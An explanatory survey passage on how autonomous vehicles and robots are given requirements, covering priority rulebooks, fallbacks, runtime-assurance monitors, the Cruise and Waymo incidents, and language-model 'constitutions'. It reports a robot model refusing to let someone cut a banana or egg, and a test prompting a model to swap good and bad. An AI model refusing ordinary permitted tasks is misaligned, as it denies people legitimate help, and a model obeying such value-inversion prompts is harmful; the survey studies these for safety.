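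The study also couldn't show that people put safety above progress. The two criteria never favoured different paths, so swapping them gave the same 84.9%. In the scenario with a cyclist, 7 of 20 people chose the path that hit the cyclist. Pohl and colleagues suspect the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified video. They want future scenarios to put safety in conflict with progress, as the stalled truck does.

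### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities, those concerning safety and liability, after an informed public debate. One of their experiments shows why the choice matters. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres away, both moving towards it, and can't avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the other lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits a vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault takes priority, the car stays in its lane, which protects the manufacturer from blame but means the car hits the vehicle there at a higher speed.

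Regulators and manufacturers can share the work of writing a rulebook. A regulator could publish a short one that leaves many rules unranked. A manufacturer could then rank some of those rules, combine rules of equal priority, or add new rules with lower priority than the existing ones. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these changes reverses a strict preference in the original. In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

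Under this scheme, the chemical plant's owner could add a rule about urgent deliveries but would have to rank it below the regulator's rule about stop signs, so the vehicle would still stop. Some vehicles need a different order from the start. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty could rank progress above road rules and drive against traffic.

The people most affected by a ranking of goals may have no part in choosing it. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that drove itself into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Anyone coming the other way would have borne the risk. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* proposes judging each path by how well it fits the reasons of the people involved. A cyclist's reasons could then count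 alongside those of a passenger in a hurry, but someone still has to set the adjustable weight given to each person.

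## Can general rules and fallback actions cover unforeseen situations?

A priority order helps a system choose among options when it can predict their outcomes. If the delivery vehicle cannot tell what is lying across its path, it cannot reliably score its options. Its designers can still prepare it for situations they did not foresee by writing general rules, such as slowing down when it cannot interpret its surroundings. They can also give it a fallback action for when it can no longer carry out its task safely.

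### Rules about danger and confusion

Marron and colleagues start from how people cope with surprises. Television footage from Japan in 2011 shows motorists turning round and driving away from an approaching tsunami. The motorists didn't need a specific rule about waves on roads, because the general rule "when sensing danger, get away" already covered them.

The proposal is to build such rules into machines in two layers. The first is the rule itself, which uses abstract concepts such as danger and getting away. The second defines, for each kind of machine, which sensor data count as danger and which movements count as getting away, so different machines can share a rule. Under the rule "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", for example, a car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a factory yard would stop at once.

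Marron and colleagues add several other principles:

- Designers should give a system responsibilities as well as goals. A driverless taxi that is responsible for its passenger, and not only for reaching an address, should find the passenger a train or another taxi if it cannot finish the trip.
- A system can probe something unfamiliar, for example by nudging an object to find out whether it is an empty box.
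- It can look further ahead in space and time. The delivery vehicle could use the plant's security cameras, or run a simulation to check that its battery will last.
- It can imitate others. If a car's lane is empty and the next lane holds a long queue, the empty lane is probably blocked and the car should join the queue.
- It can ask for help. Designers have to decide in advance whom it should contact, whether that person should be nearby or in a control centre, and what information to send.

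The list comes from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a workshop for students, and it is supported by examples instead of experiments. Some of the principles can lead to the wrong action. For example, the queue might be for a car park, and a car that copies the cars in it will wait for a space it does not need.

In the factory yard, the vehicle's cameras cannot detect the contact lens, but they can detect a worker on hands and knees in the middle of the route. If the vehicle's software classifies this as a situation it cannot interpret, the slowing-down rule makes the vehicle stop. The rule would not prevent the splashing at the puddle, because nothing in that scene is hard to interpret.

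Probing could help when a large unknown object blocks the route. The vehicle could compare a camera image with pictures on the internet, then push gently. If the object slides away easily, it is probably an empty box. But pushing is a bad idea if the object is a leaking drum or a person under a tarpaulin, so the vehicle needs enough information to determine that touching the object is harmless before it pushes.

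With general rules or fallback actions, designers no longer have to list every situation, but the vehicle has to recognise danger or confusion when it occurs. Suppose the vehicle meets 10,000 scenes a day, including five it cannot interpret. A detector that catches 80% of those five and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others would stop the vehicle about 104 times a day, and only four of those stops would be justified. The yard's managers would soon ask for a less sensitive detector, which would also miss more of the five scenes.

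Software can also be wrong without indicating any uncertainty, as when the autopilot mistook the moon for a traffic light. Marron and colleagues add that a program may leave out an unexpected object if it can record only objects from known classes.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers can calculate whether a vehicle is about to lose its last chance to stop, so this danger is much easier to detect than confusion. Runtime assurance uses this calculation to protect people from a complicated planner's mistakes. A monitor checks the planner's commands as the system runs, and if a command could lead to danger, it switches control to a simple fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

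Let R be the set of states from which the fallback is certain to work. In state x, the monitor allows the planner's command u only if

f(x, u, w) ∈ R for every permitted disturbance w

where f gives the state at the next check. Otherwise the fallback takes over. If the system starts in R, it is still in R at every later check, whatever the planner tries to do. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the planner, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse. This fits the advice of Sifakis and Harel to combine learned components with traditional model-based ones, because they consider learning alone too untrustworthy and models alone unable to cope with the complexity.

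The delivery vehicle's fallback could be to brake in a straight line. Suppose the vehicle's top speed is 3 metres per second, it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act. The vehicle may travel 0.9 metres at full speed during those 0.3 seconds, and then needs 3² / (2 × 2) = 2.25 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore brake whenever the gap ahead could be less than 3.15 metres.

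The guarantee depends on which disturbances the engineers allowed for. If a person may walk towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, they cover another 2.7 metres in the 1.8 seconds before it stops, so the gap has to be 5.85 metres. If soap on the floor halves the braking force, the gap has to be 5.4 metres even for a stationary obstacle. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle, so it would not save the contact lens.

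Runtime assurance works well against surprising behaviour by the planner, because the monitor checks each command regardless of why the planner produced it. It offers less protection against unforeseen situations in the environment. A monitor that checks only distances will let a vehicle drive through a puddle and splash people, because splashing them does not reduce their distance from the vehicle.

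### The minimal risk condition

A factory vehicle can usually stop where it is. For a car on a public road, stopping may itself be dangerous, so its designers have to choose where and how it stops. The industry calls the intended result a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name overstates the requirement. The definition in SAE International's standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

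The best stopping place depends partly on what the car can still do. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked faults in five "degraded states". An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, describes them:

| State | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Carry on until the end of the shift |
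| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to base |
| 3 | Fault that threatens the ability to drive | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Switch to a backup that slows gradually and steers away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

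State 4 resembles runtime assurance in that a simpler system takes over from the main one. The table also illustrates a general problem with fallbacks, since a car with a serious fault most needs a safe place to stop but is least able to reach one.

Besides which of its parts work, the car needs to determine whether anyone is in the way of its next movement, whether it would block an ambulance if it stayed, and how soon help could arrive. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it.

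### Cruise, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which had no one on board. According to Exponent's analysis, the Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it reached her and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It stopped 1.78 seconds later, with her underneath.

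A general rule had worked up to this point. The software had lost track of the pedestrian but detected something in the road ahead. Cruise's collision rules treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible person, so the response did not depend on recognising her.

The fallback then made things worse. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second before pulling over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It made its final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

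According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the right response was to stay put, but the software classified the impact as a side collision. Exponent found that the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, and the software had the wrong position for her.

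A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over should have ended, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. One of the cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

A monitor intended for something else finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, which made the wheels turn by different amounts. The software treated the mismatch as a fault and entered a degraded state. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). So a general check on whether the car was moving normally helped in a situation nobody had designed it for, but only 5.8 seconds after the impact.

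Exponent found no failed hardware and, apart from these errors, no software faults that could have contributed. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that, with its update, the car would have remained stationary. The update corrects the response to a person lying low in front of the car. Koopman recommends more broadly that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. In this collision, staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already pulling over.

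### Waymo, December 2025

Waiting for remote staff became a problem for Waymo's cars on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone must stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding.

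Waymo (2026) later filed a timeline with California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the company noticed no significant problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and replies slowed. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The requests therefore caused some of the blockages, but nobody outside the company can tell how many. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo points out that these include stops in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles, so one unanswered request could account for several stops if other Waymo cars queued behind the car that made it. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and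 staff had to retrieve it after the others.

City records show that the delays also affected other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency says its records undercount the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

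Reports peaked from 6 to 8 p.m., which fits a backlog that began at 5. But the backlog cannot explain why firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the electricity substation shortly after 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

Remote help has limited capacity, and a power cut affects many cars at once. In an invented example, 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day, with 20 requests a minute arriving at different times, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut turns off traffic signals and 800 cars ask for help within five minutes, the workers answer 200 of them in that time, and the last car waits another 15 minutes. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

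Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about failed signals, and a way to mark a region as having a power cut. Cars in such a region no longer need to request help at dark signals, according to a product director quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should solve the problem for power cuts, but it wouldn't help if some other event caused hundreds of cars to request help at once.

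### What each fallback took for granted

Both companies had designed a cautious response, and both responses relied on an assumption that failed:

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Pull over, out of traffic | Stop and wait for remote confirmation |
| Assumption | The software knows where the collision happened, so it can tell whether moving is safe | Remote staff will answer promptly |
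| Why it failed | The pedestrian was too low and close for the laser scanners | Many cars asked at once |
| Better response | Stay still | Cross in turn, as at a four-way stop |

The two cases suggest opposite corrections. Making every car wait for a human would prevent another dragging but worsen disruption during the next power cut. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded Cruise cars blocked traffic, may have encouraged the company to make its cars move quickly after a collision.

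Designers could set a different default action for each situation, to be used when no answer arrives. A car that has just hit something would stay still however long the wait, while one at a dark traffic light would take its turn after a minute. But the car has to identify which situation it is in, and the Cruise car had already misclassified its collision.

### Careful and competent drivers

Lawmakers can require a standard of conduct instead of prescribing an action for each case. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle for self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

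The Act leaves the details of "safely" to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim for the vehicles to have a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human ...". They must also aim for road safety in Great Britain to be better with the vehicles than without them. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

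The principles are still a draft, which the government published for consultation on 17 June 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* lists ten principles and gives 9 September as the deadline for responses. The ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists the five themes they cover: control of the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027. A summary by Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full regulatory framework.

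A United Nations regulation puts more weight on the manufacturer's evidence. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026 as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have a system for managing safety and must show in a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

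GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the proposal for a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The proposal requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and then monitoring once the vehicles are in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft sets no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach.

### Reach and testing

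A standard based on human conduct applies even to situations that its authors never considered. We can use it to judge the Cruise case without a specific rule about people trapped under cars. Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact, and would not have driven on without investigating. The standard may also cover the puddle, because the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales gives splashing pedestrians by driving through a puddle as an example of inconsiderate driving, which is an offence. A car that did this could therefore fail to travel "legally", even if nobody was hurt.

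However, the standard is a requirement, not a specification, so engineers still have to work out what the car should detect and do. Compliance is also hard to test, because someone has to decide how an imaginary driver would have behaved.

Exponent's analysis of the first impact shows how much depends on that decision. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent assumed that a human driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. That is at least 3.1 seconds, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. But a computer can react faster. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

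Koopman objects that the report keeps changing its standard of comparison, from a highly capable robot to an immature one to an ordinary human. How the car is judged also depends on when the comparison starts. Koopman looks at an earlier moment, when the pedestrian was crossing the Cruise car's own lane and the car more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. A careful driver might have slowed down, as California's traffic code requires near a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and would then have had more time to respond to what followed.

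Regulators must also decide whether a car has to match careful drivers in every situation or only on average. The British wording refers to a level of safety, which suggests an average. Under that reading, Waymo's record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would be strong evidence that its cars meet the standard. But crash records omit other harms, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

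Once a regulator publishes a test scenario, manufacturers can prepare for it, so passing no longer shows that a car can cope with something new. Examiners could keep some scenarios secret, but they can still use only those they have thought of.

A safety case is most useful here if the manufacturer has to write down in it what each fallback relies on. An examiner can then check a claim such as "remote staff answer within ten seconds", including for a day when every car asks for help at once. San Francisco's agencies have asked California to require something similar. They want companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and test them in exercises with the city, on the road where necessary. Such an exercise could deliberately overload the remote staff, without anyone having to predict whether the next overload will come from a power cut, an earthquake or a street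 parade.

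## Can a system take its requirements from plain language or from examples?

British ministers expect driverless cars to match "careful and competent" human drivers, and most customers describe what they want in equally ordinary words. Engineers usually turn such wording into formulas or code by hand, but language models can now do some of this work by translating sentences into temporal logic. Alternatively, a robot can apply the original sentence directly to what its cameras record. A program can also infer requirements from recordings of good and bad behaviour.

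### From a sentence to a formula

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, divide translation into three steps. One of their examples is "Eventually pick up the package from room A":

1. Lifting finds the phrase that describes an event and replaces it with a placeholder, which gives "Eventually prop₁".
2. Translation turns the remaining words into operators, which gives ◇prop₁.
3. Grounding replaces the placeholder with a proposition that the system can evaluate, which gives ◇pick_up(package1, roomA).

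Without the third step, neither a monitor nor a model checker can evaluate the formula, because a trace has no entry for prop₁.

Grounding relies on the system's signature, a list of its predicates (such as pick_up), its constants (such as package1 and roomA), and the type of each constant. People rarely use these exact names. Someone may ask a robot to find "the bookbag" and deliver it to "shipping", while the signature lists a backpack and a loading dock. GinSign first picks the predicate, then discards every constant of the wrong type and picks from the rest. A small language model makes each choice by comparing the phrase with the entries on the list.

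English and colleagues tested GinSign against Lang2LTL, a 2023 system, in three domains. Both systems chose the right operators every time, but their accuracy differed greatly when the propositions also had to be right.

| Domain | Constants in the signature | Lang2LTL, fully correct | GinSign, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 175 | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 44 | 59.0% | 93.4% |
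| Warehouse | 82 | 38.8% | 95.0% |

Lang2LTL did worst on the warehouse domain because the requirements there refer to objects by words unlike their names in the signature. GinSign also did worse with unfamiliar vocabulary. When it was trained on two domains and tested on the third, its F1 score for picking constants, which penalises both missed and wrong matches, fell from above 90% to between 61% and 73%. A factory with its own names for things would probably have to supply its own training examples.

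All three domains come from one benchmark with fixed vocabularies, and GinSign does not handle numbers or time limits. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most research on translation leaves out measured quantities, physical units and numerical thresholds. Cyber-physical systems need these even for simple requirements, such as staying two metres away from people.

### A faithful translation of the wrong sentence

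Experts can also write an English sentence and a formula that don't match. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives an English rule and a formula for a car that parks itself. The English rule is that if the car is not stopped, it has not sensed a red light within the last second. The formula instead forbids the car from still moving more than a second after it senses the light. A car that senses a red light and stops 0.8 seconds later breaks the English rule but satisfies the formula. The formula is more sensible, since no car can stop instantly. But a benchmark that used this pair would mark a faithful translation of the English as an error.

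Someone therefore has to compare the formula with what the customer meant. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tests language models on 15 written requirements and has them explain each formula in plain language, but fluent explanations can hide small differences. A stricter check is to generate two candidate formulas and search for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. The customer can then answer a concrete question, such as whether the car may still be rolling half a second after the light turns red. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) criticises existing methods for not using automata, the standard tool for such comparisons, to reason about what a generated formula means.

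Even a perfect translation into temporal logic leaves the gaps in a requirement. "Take the package to building C and don't touch anyone" becomes ◇at(C) ∧ □¬touch(person), which allows the delivery vehicle to soak people by driving through a puddle. A translator that added □¬splash(person) would be inventing a requirement. The customer might welcome it, but the translator would have to ask.

The signature can also be incomplete. Suppose a worker does say "don't splash anyone", but the signature has no predicate for splashing. GinSign has to choose from the list, and the closest entry may be touch(person), which would give a well-formed formula about the wrong event.

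Grounding also doesn't guarantee that the system can perceive what a name refers to. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish between a pedestrian in the world and an object that a neural network labels as a pedestrian. They connect the two with a separate requirement that, for every real pedestrian within a given range, the network must report one in almost the same place. If the network fails to do so, the car may run someone over while satisfying every formula about the pedestrians it has detected.

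### Rules with "unless"

Some requirements come from people who know a situation well but don't know formal logic, such as nurses, lawyers and ethicists. Beverley Townsend and colleagues described in 2022 how such experts could write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules for robots. For example, a robot that helps someone at home should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. But if the user is also highly distressed, it should open them anyway.

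Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues turned this style into a small formal language in 2023. Each rule names a trigger, a response, often a time limit, and any exceptions. Domain experts can still read the rules, and a program can translate them into a mathematical model and search for conflicts. Two rules conflict if some situation triggers both and no behaviour complies with both. Here is an invented pair for the delivery vehicle:

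- When a worker says "stop", the vehicle stops within one second and stays still until the worker releases it.
- When the fire alarm sounds, the vehicle clears the fire exit within ten seconds.

The search would find that the rules conflict when the vehicle is standing in the fire exit, a worker has told it to stop, and the alarm sounds before the worker releases it. The experts could then add to the first rule "unless the fire alarm is sounding, in which case the vehicle clears the exit and then stops".

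That exception would be disastrous if the worker had said "stop" because the vehicle was on top of someone's foot. The program would not report this, because neither rule mentions people trapped under vehicles. The program can find every clash between the rules it has, which is hard for people to do reliably with fifty rules, but someone still has to imagine a case to find a missing exception.

### Learning a formula from recordings

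Workers may find it easier to show good driving than to describe it. In specification mining, a program infers a formula from recorded traces. Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran published a method in 2018 that works roughly as follows:

1. People label each recorded trace as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The program asks a solver whether any formula of the smallest possible size is true of every acceptable trace and false of every unacceptable one.
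3. If there is none, the program allows a slightly larger formula and asks again. The first formula it finds is therefore as short as possible.

Suppose a careful driver operates the delivery vehicle by remote control. The vehicle records whether a person is within five metres, whether there is a puddle ahead, and whether it is going slowly. Each row below describes the only notable moment in a trace.

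| Trace | Person | Puddle | Vehicle | □(puddle → slow) | □(person → slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, acceptable | yes | yes | slow | satisfied | satisfied |
| Recorded, acceptable | no | no | fast | satisfied | satisfied |
| Recorded, unacceptable | yes | yes | fast | violated | violated |
| New | yes | no | fast | satisfied | violated |
| New | no | yes | fast | violated | satisfied |

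Both formulas fit all three recordings and are equally short, but they give opposite verdicts on both new traces. The driver may have meant a third rule, □((puddle ∧ person) → slow), because the point was to avoid splashing people. This formula also fits the recordings, but it is longer, so a search for the shortest formula would never return it.

More recordings would settle these two cases but not others. A thousand recordings would still lack most of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes/no conditions. For any missing combination, one formula that fits the recordings will require the vehicle to slow down and another will not. The recordings are therefore least informative about unforeseen situations. A program can search for traces on which the candidate formulas disagree and ask the driver about them, but this works only if the recordings include the relevant conditions. If nobody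 recorded puddles, for example, the driver would seem to slow down for some people and not others for no reason.

Mining can also fill in the numbers in a requirement. An engineer might supply the template □(person → speed < c) and let the program find the lowest limit c that every acceptable trace respects. If the driver passed people at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 metres per second, the fastest and least careful pass would set the machine's limit at just above 0.9.

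Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function instead of a formula. It looks for rewards that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice, but it has the same ambiguity. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any demonstration because it makes all behaviour equally good. Researchers have to add assumptions to get a useful answer, and inverse reward design handles the remaining doubt by choosing cautiously among several possible rewards.

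### Giving a robot its rules in English

Examples can also produce rules in plain English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a list of such rules a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They place it at the start of a language model's prompt, followed by a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction. The model judges whether the instruction violates the constitution. It doesn't need a list of propositions because it interprets the rule and the image together.

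The Google DeepMind researchers generated most of their rules automatically. They started with ordinary photographs from homes and offices and used an image generator to add something risky, such as a small child beside the robot. A language model then proposed good and bad instructions for the scene and wrote rules against the bad ones. Another procedure amended the rules by generating a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and rewriting the rule to allow for it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the procedure added an "unless" clause about minimising harm.

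They tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro on the ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's judgement of instructions with people's. In a second test, they prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow its constitution. Some of the results are below.

| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
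| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two lines called "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet and colleagues' top score of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. In ordinary use, that constitution improved agreement by only about four percentage points, from 83.6% to 87.7%. Even this comparison favours the constitution, because the model without one had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable. A two-line text did slightly better than one as long as a short novel. Most of the good judgement evidently came from the model, and detailed rules mattered mainly when something had corrupted that judgement.

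Amendments did not always help either. Ten rounds of amendment made Asimov's laws perform worse in both tests. In a live video demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues consider that a moral question on which people disagree.

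AI models find it easier to recognise a danger in a written description than to respect a limit in a real scene. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading models of September 2025 on a new version of the benchmark. Given written scenarios based on hospital records, the three best models averaged 92.3% at picking the most likely injury from four options. In another test, the models saw an image, were given a physical limit, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and had to point to objects they could safely handle. They pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. In a video test, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the last moment when an injury could be prevented to within half a second in only 56% of clips.

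*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that a newer model is significantly better at following physical limits and detecting people nearby. The model plans a robot's steps, and a second model controls the movements. In tests, it halted a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

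The model that moves the robot needs testing too, since it may carry out a dangerous instruction that another model would have flagged. *HazardArena* (2026) tests this with a real robot arm on five kinds of task, each in a safe and an unsafe version, with 100 trials for every combination of model, training and instruction. The experimenters separately record unsafe actions that the arm completes and those it only begins.

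### Choosing a fallback after an anomaly

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that consults a language model only when something unusual happens, rather than about every movement. The paper's example is a delivery drone whose landing site turns out to be on fire. The drone could still land there precisely, so a monitor that checks only its position and speed would find nothing wrong.

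A small, fast model first converts a description of the current scene into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this list with those of scenes from earlier, uneventful flights. If even the closest matches are too different, the scene counts as an anomaly. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold to pass 95% of ordinary scenes, so about one in 20 raises a false alarm. A larger, slower language model then decides whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which fallback to use, such as landing in a field.

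The drone keeps flying while it waits for the language model to answer. Its controller plans a path to every available fallback and makes all the paths share the same first stretch, which is long enough to cover the wait. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the model chose. An earlier method that ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and planning a way out only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

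Sinha and colleagues also proved that the drone will reach the chosen fallback, assuming that the model responds in time, that at least one fallback was reachable at the start and that the drone moves exactly as predicted. The proof does not cover whether the choice is good. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about written descriptions of unusual flights, it chose correctly between continuing and falling back in 90% of cases, but missed 11% of the real dangers. In the hardware tests, it took almost 19 seconds on average. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in the simulation, would cover 47 metres in that time.

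Boats move slowly enough to wait longer for a model's answer. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built a similar fallback for a small autonomous vessel. Software draws numbered paths on the camera image, all of them on the water, and the model picks one or has the boat hold its position. An operator on shore can take over at any time.

The researchers tested the models' choices on 40 harbour scenes with fires, divers' flags, people overboard or warning signs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model, a version of GPT-5, chose an acceptable path in 27 scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 18, and always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 20. With so few scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap. The researchers also selected the best model from about 20 models and settings using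 the same 40 scenes, which tends to overstate its performance.

The failures occurred mostly where the clue was small. Of the models' descriptions of scenes with a diver's flag, 64% were in the worst quarter of all descriptions, compared with 1% for scenes with fires. Some of the diver's flag descriptions included advice to slow down and keep clear but didn't mention the flag. That advice sounds sensible, but it doesn't tell the operator that there are people under the water.

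Christensen and colleagues then made five runs on the water past a diver's flag. Every step worked, from the alert to the operator taking over, but they raised the alerts by hand and the model took about 30 seconds to respond.

Both systems choose from options that designers have prepared. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) also has models propose the fallback. In its examples, a drone finds a safe roof to land on and a four-legged robot keeps away from a chemical spill. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that this method counts a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state. Designers no longer have to list the fallbacks, but the method still depends on having known failure states to compare them with.

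### More cases covered, fewer guarantees

The best argument for using language models is that they can apply a rule to cases its author never considered, which no formula over a fixed list of propositions could do. One of the generated constitutions includes a rule that the robot should avoid causing people distress. A model that detected the puddle and the people beside it could infer that speeding through would break this rule, although nobody had written anything about puddles.

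Sermanet and colleagues found some evidence that rules carry over in this way. They generated a six-rule constitution from photographs of homes and offices, then tested it on questions based on hospital injury reports. The constitution raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement with people from 89.7% to 94.7%. But a different constitution, with three amended rules, lowered GPT-4 Turbo's agreement from 90.6% to 89.7%. Designers can't predict from the text of a rule how a given model will apply it, so they have to test each constitution with each model.

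Testing can't replace the kind of check that a formula allows. If a language model passed all 164 image tests in the benchmark by Jindal and colleagues, the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths would give 95% confidence only that its failure rate on similar cases is no more than 1.8%. A delivery vehicle that made a thousand such judgements a day might then get 18 wrong. The 1.8% limit doesn't apply to cases unlike those in the test, which are the ones designers hoped the model would handle.

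Designers can limit the damage from a model's mistakes by restricting what it decides. Christensen and colleagues' model can pick a poor path, but it can't steer the boat ashore if the software has identified the water correctly. Runtime assurance would similarly let a language model choose the delivery vehicle's route and speed while a verified monitor keeps control of the brakes. This protection is weaker where the right fallback depends on interpreting the situation, as it did for the Cruise car with a pedestrian underneath.

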